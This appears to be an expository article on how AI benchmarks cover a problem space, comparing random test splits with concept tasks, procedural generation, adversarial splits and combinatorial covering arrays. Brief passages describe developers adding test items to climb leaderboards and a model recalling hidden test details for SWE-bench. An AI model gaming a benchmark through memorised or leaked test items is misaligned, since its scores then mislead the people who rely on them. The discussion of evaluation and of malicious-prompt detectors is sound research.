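# Building AI benchmarks that cover the problem space: concept tasks, procedural generation and adversarial construction compared with random test splits

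## Benchmarks, test sets and the demand for coverage

In machine learning, a benchmark is a set of test questions, or a program that produces them, and a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare systems. Moritz Hardt notes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, that heads of technology companies now also recite to shareholders their results on MMLU, a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions.

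For decades the usual way to build a benchmark was to collect a large dataset, set part of it aside at random and report the average score on that part. In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Science, 2023), Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues argued that this procedure does not ensure that the test includes the situations in which the system has to work. A benchmark's coverage is how much of that range of situations its questions include.

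### The parts of a benchmark

CIFAR-10, a small image collection that Krizhevsky describes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, consists of 60,000 colour pictures, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as frogs, trucks and ships. In this dataset, an instance, or item, is one picture with its correct label, and the task is to put pictures into the right classes. A classifier earns 1 for each picture it labels correctly and 0 for each it gets wrong. The aggregate score is the average over all the test pictures, expressed here as percentage accuracy. Other tasks need other measures, and Burnell and colleagues mention speed, output quality and the total reward a system collects.

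Many benchmarks combine several tasks, so someone has to decide how much each one counts. The leaderboard for BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, combines them into one overall score. Burnell and colleagues point out that a simple average gives a task about sports as much weight as a task about cause and effect.

CIFAR-10 has a training set of 50,000 pictures, from which a classifier learns, and a test set of 10,000, with exactly 1,000 chosen at random from each class. Developers often hold back part of the training set for validation. They might train five versions of a classifier on 45,000 pictures, compare them on the remaining 5,000, and run only the best one on the test set. Without a validation set, they would have to choose the best version by its test score, and that score would tend to overstate its accuracy on new pictures because the version was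 chosen for scoring well.

### Why the random split became standard

The reasoning behind random test splits depends on the assumption that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each item comes from the same distribution and no draw influences another. Drawing balls from an urn meets this condition if someone returns each ball and shakes the urn before the next draw. If the pictures in a dataset also meet it, a randomly chosen part is a fair sample of whatever produced the whole.

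Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out what follows. For a classifier f and n test items, each a picture xᵢ with its label yᵢ, the empirical error is

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Developers can compute this number. What they want to know is the expected error,

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

the average over everything the source could produce. The empirical error is a sound estimate of the expected error on three conditions: the test items played no part in building the classifier, they are i.i.d. draws from the distribution in question, and there are enough of them. CIFAR-10 has enough for most purposes. If a classifier's true error is 10%, the luck of the draw moves the measured figure by about 0.3 percentage points, taking one standard error.

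A test on held-out items also exposes memorising. A program that stored all 50,000 training pictures with their labels and guessed on any new picture would get every training item right, but only about one in ten test items. Early researchers in pattern recognition had very little data and often tested a classifier on the same items they had used to design it. A 1973 textbook listed "testing on the training data" as a common mistake.

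In theory, the best test is a large fresh sample for every new classifier. Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan explain in *Datasets*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, that hardly anyone does this because collecting data is slow and expensive, whereas splitting an existing dataset costs almost nothing. The method also appealed to funders. In the mid-1980s, when government agencies had grown wary of promises about artificial intelligence, Charles Wayne of the American defence research agency DARPA commissioned shared speech datasets and judged the programme's projects by their results on them. The computer scientist Kenneth Church later called this arrangement "glamour-and-deceit-proof". One of the datasets, TIMIT, released in 1988, already had separate training and test parts.

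The same chapter recounts an episode in which following the i.i.d. assumption made a benchmark easier. MNIST, for years the standard benchmark for reading handwritten digits, was built from a government dataset whose training digits came from Census Bureau employees and whose test digits came from high-school students. MNIST's creators mixed the two sources and split the mixture afresh. This made the training and test data alike, as the theory requires, but it removed a harder and arguably more useful test of whether a system trained on the employees' digits could read the students' digits.

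### Language models and contamination

Developers train large language models on text from across the web without first splitting it into training and test sets, so people now assemble test sets separately. As Hardt puts it, evaluators neither know nor control what a model saw before the test. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 43.3% included items their authors had written by hand, 42.6% reused data from older benchmarks and 31.2% included items that a language model had generated. Most drew on more than one source.

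Contamination, the presence of test instances or close copies of them in a model's training data, casts doubt on Freiesleben and Zezulka's first condition, that the test items played no part in building the system. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes four common routes. Web crawlers pick up the benchmark's own files; blog posts and worked solutions repeat its questions; collections of questions and answers for later rounds of training include very similar items; and some developers deliberately add test items to climb a leaderboard. Restricting access gives only limited protection, because copies of a new benchmark soon appear in forums and derived datasets, according to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026).

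OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a prominent coding benchmark, partly because models had memorized some of its problems and partly because many of its hidden tests rejected correct repairs. The benchmark consists of 500 programming problems from public software projects, and a model passes a problem if its repair of the code passes the hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes using one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original human repair or exact details of the problem text. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that reviewers thought almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one case, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, and the model's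 written reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes.

Training data can contain test items in reworded form as well as verbatim. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the published training data of the language model Olmo 3. They found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, verbatim in one of Olmo 3's training datasets, an error the Olmo team has since corrected. They also looked for training examples that are worded differently from a test item but whose solution is enough to solve it, which they call semantic duplicates. They found these for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for about 76% of the problems in a test set from the programming contest site CodeForces. The best of the filters that developers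 normally use removed only 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and all the filters together removed 10.87%.

In their training experiments, the researchers split MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems, in half at random, trained Olmo 3 on copies or reworded versions of one half, and tested it on both. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. It did not rise on a related benchmark of detective puzzles, though this comparison is weak because the model scored close to chance on it before training. A gain on held-out items is usually taken as evidence of learning rather than memorising, and the model did learn something here, but apparently something specific to MuSR.

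One way to prevent leaks is to keep the test secret. The American standards institute NIST announced a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data their developers cannot see, as reported in PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Secrecy does not improve coverage, however, since a thousand secret questions about one narrow topic still cover only that topic. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science accordingly advises evaluators choosing a benchmark to consider how well it covers the space of relevant tasks and, as a separate point, the risk of contamination.

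### The claim about coverage

The problem space of a system is the set of all situations it is supposed to handle. Features describe this space and are properties of a situation that may affect performance. For an image classifier, these might be the kind of object, the lighting and the viewing angle. A cell is the part of the problem space with one particular combination of feature values, such as trucks seen from behind at night.

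Burnell and colleagues argue that nobody can judge how well a system performs across situations unless the benchmark covers the problem space comprehensively, and that collecting a large dataset and splitting it at random "does not assure this coverage". A random split reproduces the proportions of the full dataset, including its gaps. If 12 of 60,000 pictures showed trucks at night, a random test set of 10,000 would contain about two of them, and if the collectors had photographed trucks only by day, it would contain none. An evaluator cannot easily check for such gaps afterwards. Burnell and colleagues note that, because training takes so much data, the datasets are often poorly curated and lack the labels for properties such as lighting and angle that would reveal a gap.

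Separately collected test sets for language models have a similar weakness. Among the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 12.3% took all their items from readily available datasets, and only 17.1% drew any items at random from a defined task space. They give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition taken without calculators. The setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's AIME score is a poor guide to how it handles large numbers, and adding more AIME questions would not change that.

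Burnell and colleagues suggest several remedies. A concept task tests one concept, such as the boundary of a shape, through many different instances. In systematic variation, the builder picks the important features in advance and changes them from instance to instance. A procedural generator is a program that turns parameters, such as an object, an angle and a light source, into a test instance and its correct answer. Adversarial construction means writing, selecting or searching for instances because some model fails them.

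They make the coverage argument in one paragraph of an article that is mostly about how researchers should report results. They support it with no new experiment and say only that procedural and adversarial generation "might be useful". Other evidence is needed to judge whether these remedies work and how coverage could be measured.

### Average, per-situation and worst-case performance

People want a test to show at least three things: how well a system does on average, how well it does in each kind of situation, and how badly it does at worst. A system can do very well on one of these measures and very badly on another.

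Burnell and colleagues give the example of a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. A later breakdown showed that it misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin. The overall error rate conceals this gap because it weights each group's error rate by that group's share of the test set. If darker-skinned women made up 5% of the faces, their errors would add only 1.7 percentage points to the overall error rate. Changing the shares also changes the average, so the same program would score higher on a test of only lighter-skinned faces.

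A benchmark's average score can describe a model's accuracy on its fixed questions or on the wider population of similar questions. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, separates the two. Accuracy on the wider population is more uncertain, and two models may differ reliably on the fixed questions but not on that population. Neither figure measures accuracy on kinds of question that the benchmark leaves out.

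Measuring performance per situation requires enough test instances of every situation that matters, including rare ones. Each result is still an average. The 34.5% is a mean over all the darker-skinned women in the test, and the program may have done far worse in poor light or at an odd angle.

Worst-case error is the largest error a system makes anywhere in a stated problem space, and random sampling is a slow way to find it. A random test of 10,000 pictures has about a 14% chance of missing a fault that affects one picture in 5,000. If the fault occurs only in a cell that the dataset lacks, the test will always miss it. A deliberate search is more likely to find such faults, but its failure rate does not estimate the average error rate, because the search selects instances that are hard rather than common. In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) reviewed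 257 papers and found that some researchers sample typical inputs while others probe for failures. They concluded that the choice depends on the purpose of the evaluation.

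## What a random split measures and what it misses

The case against relying on a random split has four premises:

1. A random test set estimates average performance on the data that someone collected.
2. Situations that are rare in those data get few test items or none.
3. Situations that nobody collected are missing from the training part and the test part alike.
4. Shortcuts, meaning patterns that lead to right answers on the dataset without the ability the test is for, occur in both parts and so raise the score.

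The first premise is also the main reason to use random splits, so the dispute is about how much the other three matter in practice.

### An average over the collected data

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues describe the guarantee from a random test result as a contract about a model's aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution.

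The limits of this contract are easier to see after dividing the problem space into cells. If p_c is the share of the collected distribution that falls in cell c, and R_c(f) is the classifier's error rate there, the expected error is

R(f) = Σ p_c R_c(f).

A large random test measures this sum well, but the total can hide large differences between cells, as with the face classifier. In a NIST evaluation, language models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. Success on the table problems depended more on the particular question than it did on the logic task, where a model was more likely to answer the same question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next.

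### Rare situations

Suppose a situation makes up 0.1% of the data. A random test set of 1,000 items has about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of containing no examples of it, and otherwise usually contains only one or two. A model that always fails in this situation loses 0.1 percentage points of accuracy on average. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the standard error of a 1,000-item score is about 0.95 points, so the loss would be too small to detect.

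Enlarging a random test set is a slow way to cover rare situations. If a situation occurs in one of every 1,000 items, an evaluator needs about 3,000 random items for a 95% chance of including it at all. Measuring the error rate in that situation to within ten percentage points takes about 100 examples of it, and so about 100,000 random items.

Rare situations also add up to a large share of cases. Ten features with two values each define 1,024 combinations. Even if all of these were equally frequent, a random test of 1,000 items would miss about 385 of them, and unequal frequencies would raise that number. *Automatic Construction of Evaluation Suites for Natural Language Generation Datasets* (Mille, Dhole and colleagues, 2021) adds that models usually do well on common examples, which raise the overall score.

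Whether this is a flaw depends on what the score is for. If all errors are equally serious, the average is right to give rare situations little weight. This becomes a problem when a rare error is very serious or when a system handles an enormous number of requests. If a system gives a harmful reply to one request in ten million, a test of 10,000 requests would almost certainly miss it, but about 100 such replies would occur in a billion requests.

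Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) offer a partial remedy in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each test query, they estimate the probability that it produces an unwanted behaviour, such as help with a dangerous chemical synthesis. They found that the largest probability grows predictably with the number of queries, and used this to forecast behaviour for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. An evaluator can learn something about rare failures from a modest sample, provided that later users ask the same kinds of question.

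### Situations nobody collected

A situation missing from the dataset, such as trucks at night when every photo was taken by day, has a p_c of zero. For example, the news summarisation datasets MLSum and XSum predate the Covid-19 pandemic, so neither their training nor their test articles mention it. Mille and colleagues therefore collected articles about Covid-19 as an additional test. Across their experiments, they found that random test sets overestimated performance on realistic inputs about new topics.

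One way to estimate the size of this effect is to leave an entire source out of training. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) does this with classifiers that detect malicious prompts to language models. One classifier used the internal activations of the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen malicious prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, was 0.997 on held-out prompts from the datasets used in training. When the researchers left out one dataset at a time and tested on that one, the AUC was 0.912. The probability of a wrong ranking therefore rose about thirtyfold, from 0.3% to 8.8%. Every model in the comparison did worse on the datasets left out of training.

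Part of the drop may come from new kinds of attack in the missing dataset. *When Benchmarks Lie* points to another cause, which is that a classifier can score well by using patterns peculiar to its training datasets when the test prompts come from those same datasets.

### Shortcuts in both parts

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in which classifiers have to recognise 20 kinds of object. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of a picture as a list of numbers and applies a linear rule to that list. Their average precision on horses was almost the same, at 81.60 for the network and 80.45 for the Fisher vector classifier. Average precision runs from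 0 to 100 and is high when a classifier ranks pictures with a horse above pictures without one.

The researchers then traced each classifier's output back to the pixels that contributed most to it. For the neural network, these were on the horse and rider, but for the Fisher vector classifier they were often on a copyright watermark at the bottom left of the picture. About a fifth of the horse pictures had one, which the benchmark's makers had overlooked. When the researchers cut the watermark out of one of these pictures, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they added the watermark to a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier's answer changed from car to horse.

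The test score could not expose the problem, because the training and test pictures came from the same collection and both included watermarked horses. The watermark explains only part of the score, since four in five horse pictures had none. Many of the unmarked pictures showed riding competitions, where the classifier relied partly on the hurdles. A breakdown by class might have raised suspicion, because the same classifier scored only between 42 and 60 on birds, cats, cows, dogs and sheep. The neural network also used a shortcut, recognising some aeroplanes by the plain blue strips that the researchers' software had added to make the pictures square.

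Random splits can also help find shortcuts. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) took the questions from several visual benchmarks, without the images, and divided them at random into five parts. They trained a language model on four parts, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until the model had answered every question. Training raised the model's score by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench, which asks about rooms and objects shown on video, and by 13.1 points on CV-Bench, which uses still images. Some of the shortcuts were very simple. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer 2, and in the CV-Bench questions about which of two objects is closer, books were the closer object in 60 of 64 cases.

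A model can pick up these patterns without access to the test set. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 separate questions that they generated with VSI-Bench's templates. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. Anyone who saw only the first figure would probably conclude the model had become much better at judging space.

Some benchmarks are harder to exploit. MMMU's questions demand specialist knowledge, and training the language model on some of them lowered its score on the rest by 0.7 points. OpenAI's GPT-4o still answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, but Brown and colleagues attribute this mostly to knowledge it already had.

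Written data can contain less visible shortcuts. Language examiners set different essay topics for different levels, so in a collection of exam essays the topic partly reveals the writer's level. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) describes how a classifier trained to estimate the level can use the topic instead. A random split preserves this link in the test essays. The researchers therefore also tested each classifier on an entire collection excluded from its training, where relying on topics would lower its accuracy.

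### Equal scores, different behaviour

Even without any shortcuts that help on the test set, a training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues call such a procedure underspecified. It returns one of these models more or less by chance, and the random test gives no reason to prefer another.

They demonstrated this with ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used neural network, varying only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test pictures, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. They then ran stress tests, which check how a model handles specially chosen inputs. On heavily pixelated versions of the test pictures, the copies averaged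 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. Scores on the ordinary pictures were little help in predicting which copies would do best on the pixelated ones.

The spread was smaller on some other tests. The standard deviation was 0.3 points on brightened pictures and 0.2 points on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The ObjectNet figure was about twice that for the same classes in ImageNet. All the copies did badly on ObjectNet, averaging 25.9%, so the main problem there was a general drop in accuracy.

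In the same study, researchers trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again varying only the random starting weights of the final training stage. The versions gave similar results for the four types of camera in the training data, but their results varied more for a fifth type that was absent from training. A statistical test suggested that the smaller number of pictures (287, against 3,712 in the standard test) did not explain this. In a similar experiment with photographs of skin conditions, accuracy varied between versions for some skin types, but chance could explain the variation for most of them.

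### The dispute over random splits

Researchers in language processing have argued about whether to use random splits. The argument began with concerns about the standard split, a fixed division of a dataset that everyone uses. Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, worried that years of work on one fixed test set would favour systems that happened to suit it. They studied part-of-speech taggers, which label each word as a noun, verb and so on, using a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles.

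Gorman and Bedrick compared six published taggers that still ran properly. On the standard split, they reproduced the published ranking, and every difference was statistically significant. Most of the ranking held up when they repeated the comparison on 20 random splits, but the Stanford tagger was significantly better than LAPOS, the next tagger in the ranking, on only one split and scored lower on two. On a corrected and slightly smaller version of the data, the Stanford tagger was never significantly better than LAPOS and scored lower on 14 splits. They concluded that anyone who claims a new best system should check the result on many random splits.

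Repeated random splits show how much an average score depends on which items land in the test set. They also give rare items more chances to be tested. If each test set contains 10% of the data, a given item has an 88% chance of appearing in at least one of 20 test sets. However, repeated splitting doesn't change the item's weight in the average, and it cannot add situations missing from the dataset or remove its shortcuts.

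Gorman and Bedrick also noticed that the taggers scored slightly higher on random splits than on the standard one, and suggested that this was because they had shuffled individual sentences. In the standard split, the word "asbestos" appears 15 times in a single training article but only once in the test set. Shuffling would spread such an article's sentences across the training and test sets, which makes the test easier. It also weakens the i.i.d. assumption, since sentences from one article are not independent.

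Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, replied that random splits are also too optimistic. They compared results on different splits with results on new samples from similar sources, where an ordinary user would expect the system to work. The new samples included Xinhua news agency text for a tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal* and tweets from a later day for a model trained on tweets.

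Their experiments covered seven tasks: tagging, predicting emojis in tweets, sorting news headlines by subject, writing headlines, estimating translation quality, and two probing tasks, which test what information a language model's internal representation of a sentence contains. One probing task was to identify a word in the sentence, and the other was to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped.

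The researchers tried two harder alternatives to random splits. In the length split, they used the longest sentences, about 10% of the data, as the test set. In the other, they tried to make the training and test sets as different as possible by Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one distribution must be moved, and how far, to turn it into the other. Finding the split that maximizes this distance is computationally infeasible, so they picked an item at random and used its nearest neighbours as the test set, repeating this five times. They call these splits adversarial, although they did not use any model's mistakes to select them.

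Most scores in the table are error reductions, r = (p_s − p_b)/(1 − p_b), where p_s is the system's performance and p_b is that of a simple baseline, usually random guessing. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the baseline. The exception is translation quality, where the score is the size of the prediction error, so lower is better.

| Task | Random split | Length split | Adversarial split | New sample |
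|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Word identification (probing) | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Word swap (probing) | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Headline writing | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Translation quality (error) | 0.626 | 0.621 | 0.711 | 0.767 |
| Emoji prediction | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
| News classification | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |

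Random splits overestimated performance on all seven tasks, length splits on five and adversarial splits on four. The largest gap was in the word-swap task, where the score fell from 0.808 to 0.450. If guessing gets half the answers right, that is a drop in accuracy from about 90% to 72.5%. The drop was much smaller for tagging, but enough to change a comparison between systems. Removing one component of the tagger lowered its score on random splits from 0.962 to 0.952 but raised it on the new sample from 0.927 to 0.930.

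The mean squared difference from the new-sample results was 0.030 for random splits, 0.015 for length splits and 0.011 for adversarial splits. Harder splits therefore predicted those results better overall, although the word-swap task alone accounts for more than half of each figure. Harder splits could also be too pessimistic, as in emoji prediction, where the model did worse than guessing on the adversarial split. Søgaard and colleagues recommend using several independent test sets where possible and deliberately biased splits otherwise.

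Some of the gap comes from changes over time, which fits the premise about uncollected situations. For example, newspapers increasingly wrote "US" instead of "U.S.". In one experiment, the researchers trained models to write headlines using articles from either 1994–1998 or 1999–2003, then tested both on articles from 2004. On a measure of word overlap with the real headlines, the model trained on older articles scored 0.161 and the model trained on newer ones scored 0.208, while copying the article's first sentence scored 0.110. The researchers selected the new samples to be similar to the original data, but a sceptic could object that a random split was never meant to predict next year's language.

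### When rankings hold

A fairer way to test whether a random split predicts accuracy on new data is to collect that data in the same way as the original. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website and a similar period, gave paid workers the original labelling instructions, and assembled 10,000 new test pictures. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new pictures, with the best model falling from 83% to 72%.

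They divided the change in error into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′).

L_S and L_S′ are a model's error rates on the old and new test sets, and L_D and L_D′ are its expected error rates on the distributions behind them. The gap between L_S and L_S′ is the sum of three differences. L_S − L_D reflects years of tuning models on the same test pictures, L_D − L_D′ reflects a difference between the two distributions, and L_D′ − L_S′ is sampling error, which is only about one point with 10,000 pictures. Newer models tended to lose less accuracy on the new test than older ones, which suggests that tuning was not the main cause, since their developers had the most opportunity to adapt them to the old pictures. New accuracy followed the line 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%, so each point gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of about 1.1 points on the new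 one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were somewhat harder, despite their efforts to match the originals.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later found that much of this difference came from measurement error in the replication. Recht and colleagues had controlled for selection frequency, the share of human labellers who agreed that a picture showed its class, but errors in measuring this share biased their choice of pictures. After Engstrom and colleagues remeasured it and corrected for the bias, only about 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

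These results support the first premise. Scores from a random test set seem to carry over reasonably well to new data from the same process, and the models' ranking held even before the correction. The results have little bearing on the premises about missing situations and shortcuts, because repeating the collection process repeats its gaps and regularities.

Tests of language models show a similar pattern. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had a model reword nearly 53,000 questions from six benchmarks five times each, keeping the meaning and the answer choices, and then tested 34 language models. On MMLU, 28 models scored lower on the reworded questions than on the originals, five scored about the same and one scored higher. For 15% to 30% of questions, an average model gave at least two different answers to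 versions of the same question. The rankings barely changed, however. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, was above 0.9 on every benchmark. Some of the drop in scores may come from faulty rewording or from models having seen the original questions in training.

Rankings are more stable when models differ greatly. Average scores in this study ranged from 24%, roughly the level of guessing, to 87%, and the ImageNet models ranged from 21% to 83%. The order is less reliable among models with similar scores. On the new ImageNet pictures, the model that had been first came third and the one that had been fourth came first. Their old scores had differed by only 0.4 points. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 are an extreme case, because the researchers could learn almost nothing from their nearly identical test scores about which would cope best with damaged pictures.

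Rankings also become less reliable when the task changes. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compares language models' rankings on common-sense tests with their rankings on practical tasks. Models typically moved by six or seven places, and the top three on a benchmark were seldom the top three on a task. Someone choosing a model for a particular job would learn little from its rank on such a benchmark.

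## What it means to cover a problem space

A test set made by random split contains only the kinds of cases the collectors happened to gather. To improve on this, a builder needs a description of the problem space and a way to measure how much of it the test items cover. The usual method, which comes from software testing, is to list the features that matter, give each one a small number of values, and count the combinations that appear in the test.

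### Counting combinations

Suppose someone is testing a program that recognises road vehicles in photographs and picks five features with four values each:

- lighting: midday, dawn, dusk, night
- viewing angle: front, side, rear, above
- vehicle: (1) car, (2) van, (3) bus, (4) truck
- weather: (1) dry, (2) rain, (3) snow, (4) fog
- background: (1) city, (2) village, (3) fields, (4) forest

These features divide the problem space into 4⁵ = 1,024 cells. Photographing every cell may cost too much, so the builder might aim to include every pair of values instead, such as a truck at night or a bus in fog. Five features form ten pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, which gives 160 value pairs. Each photograph contains ten of them, so covering all 160 takes at least 16 photographs.

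Sixteen photographs are enough. Each entry in this table represents one photograph, and its three digits stand for the vehicle, the weather and the background.

| Lighting | Front | Side | Rear | Above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midday | 111 | 222 | 333 | 444 |
| Dawn | 234 | 143 | 412 | 321 |
| Dusk | 342 | 431 | 124 | 213 |
| Night | 423 | 314 | 241 | 132 |

For example, the entry 143 stands for a car in fog among fields, seen from the side at dawn. In each digit position, every value occurs once in every row and once in every column, so each vehicle appears once in each kind of light and once from each angle. Any two digit positions also include all 16 possible pairs of values. Testers call such a set a covering array.

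Sixteen photographs from randomly chosen cells would cover only about 64% of the pairs on average, because each pair has a (15/16)¹⁶ ≈ 36% chance of being absent from all of them. It would take about 90 random photographs to have a 95% chance of covering every pair.

Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, give the general formula for t-way coverage:

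CCᵗ(D) = |Dᵗ| / |Uᵗ|.

D is the test set, Dᵗ is the set of combinations of t feature values that appear in it, and Uᵗ is the set of all valid combinations of that size. Valid combinations exclude impossible ones, such as snowfall inside a tunnel. Continuous properties, such as brightness, must first be divided into ranges.

The sixteen chosen photographs contain all 160 pairs, so two-way coverage is 100%. They contain only 160 of the 640 triples, so three-way coverage is 25%. Sixteen random photographs would reach about 22%, so the careful choice helps very little beyond pairs. For example, the table has a truck at night, a truck from behind and a rear view at night, but no truck from behind at night. Covering every triple takes 64 photographs, and covering every combination of all five features takes 1,024.

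Larger problems do not always need many more tests. Ten on-off features define 1,024 cells, but *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives six tests that cover every pair of values for any two features. By the formula the paper cites, ten tests are enough for 126 such features. Finding the smallest set becomes much harder when some pairs are forbidden. This problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly, and testers mostly use approximate methods.

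### Why small combinations might be enough

Covering pairs can be useful in ordinary software because failures rarely require a combination of five features. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, counted how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger each failure. For example, if a microwave oven's controller fails only when the power is on "High" and the time is 20 minutes, the number is two, and a test set that covers every pair of settings will find the fault.

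Researchers analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. One of those studies covered 109 recalls of medical devices. Testing all pairs of settings would have detected 97% of the flaws in those devices, and the most complex flaw took four conditions to trigger. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures, and no failure needed more than six.

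A system with 20 inputs and ten possible values for each has 10²⁰ combinations, but one tool covers every pair of values with 180 tests. Kuhn and colleagues estimated that about 20,000 tests would cover all combinations of four values. Pairwise tests can miss many bugs, though. On the planning software of NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft, they found over 80% of two kinds of bug but only about half of the engine and interface bugs. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* therefore recommends covering combinations of four to six values for strong assurance.

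This evidence is incomplete because only 109 of 342 recalls of software-controlled devices came with enough detail to count the conditions that triggered the fault, and faults that need many conditions at once are less likely to appear in error reports. Kuhn and colleagues also limited their conclusion to software whose behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events.

Machine-learning systems also differ from ordinary software in how consistently they fail. A software fault that depends on two settings usually appears whenever both are present, but an image classifier might misread only 20% of trucks in fog. A test with one photograph of a truck in fog would then miss the problem four times out of five, and it would take 14 photographs to have a 95% chance of catching it. Full pairwise coverage requires only one item for each pair, so it can miss such problems.

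Wan and Wang (2026), in *M³-Test*, tried pairwise coverage on four models that answer questions about pictures. They distorted the pictures in five ways, such as blur and noise, and altered the questions in five ways, such as typing errors and odd spacing, with each change made at four strengths. This gave 400 picture-question combinations. They ran all of them on 1,500 questions, so they could check exactly which failures a smaller test would have missed.

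They then looked at the questions that a model answered correctly in their original form and under all 40 single distortions. Two models from the Qwen family failed 29% and 26% of these questions under at least one combination of distortions, even though they failed fewer than 0.6% of the individual tests with combined distortions. An average over the tests would have made these models look almost fully robust.

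If the types and strengths of the two distortions count as four features, 25 tests cover every pair of values from different features. The table gives the share of vulnerable questions that 25 tests per question found, as a range across the four models.

| How the 25 tests were chosen | Vulnerable questions found |
|---|---|
| At random | 40–46% |
| To cover every pair of values | 51–57% |
| Strongest distortions first | 61–68% |
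| In an order learned from other models' failures | 66–80% |

Spreading the tests out worked better than choosing them at random, but simply starting with the strongest distortions worked better still. The learned order worked best, though it requires complete results from other models, which take a lot of resources to collect.

### Comparing the test with the training data

Two-way coverage compares a test with a list of possibilities. It does not reveal whether the model has already seen the same combinations in training. Set-difference coverage compares the two datasets directly:

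SDCCᵗ(D_T, D_S) = |D_Tᵗ \ D_Sᵗ| / |D_Tᵗ|.

This measure is the share of combinations in the test set D_T that are missing from the training set D_S. Its name can be misleading, because 0 means that the training set contains every combination in the test and 1 means that it contains none. Builders who generate items with a program can set the value by withholding combinations from training.

Cody and colleagues tested this measure on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained a neural network on 9,000 upright digits, then tested it on 10,000 digits at each rotation from 15 to 90 degrees, in steps of 15. They described each picture by four features: which digit it was, whether the digit has a closed loop, its average brightness, and its position on a map of the pictures. To make the map, they used an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a few numbers and rebuilds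 it from them. They then reduced these numbers to two coordinates and divided the resulting square into 25 regions.

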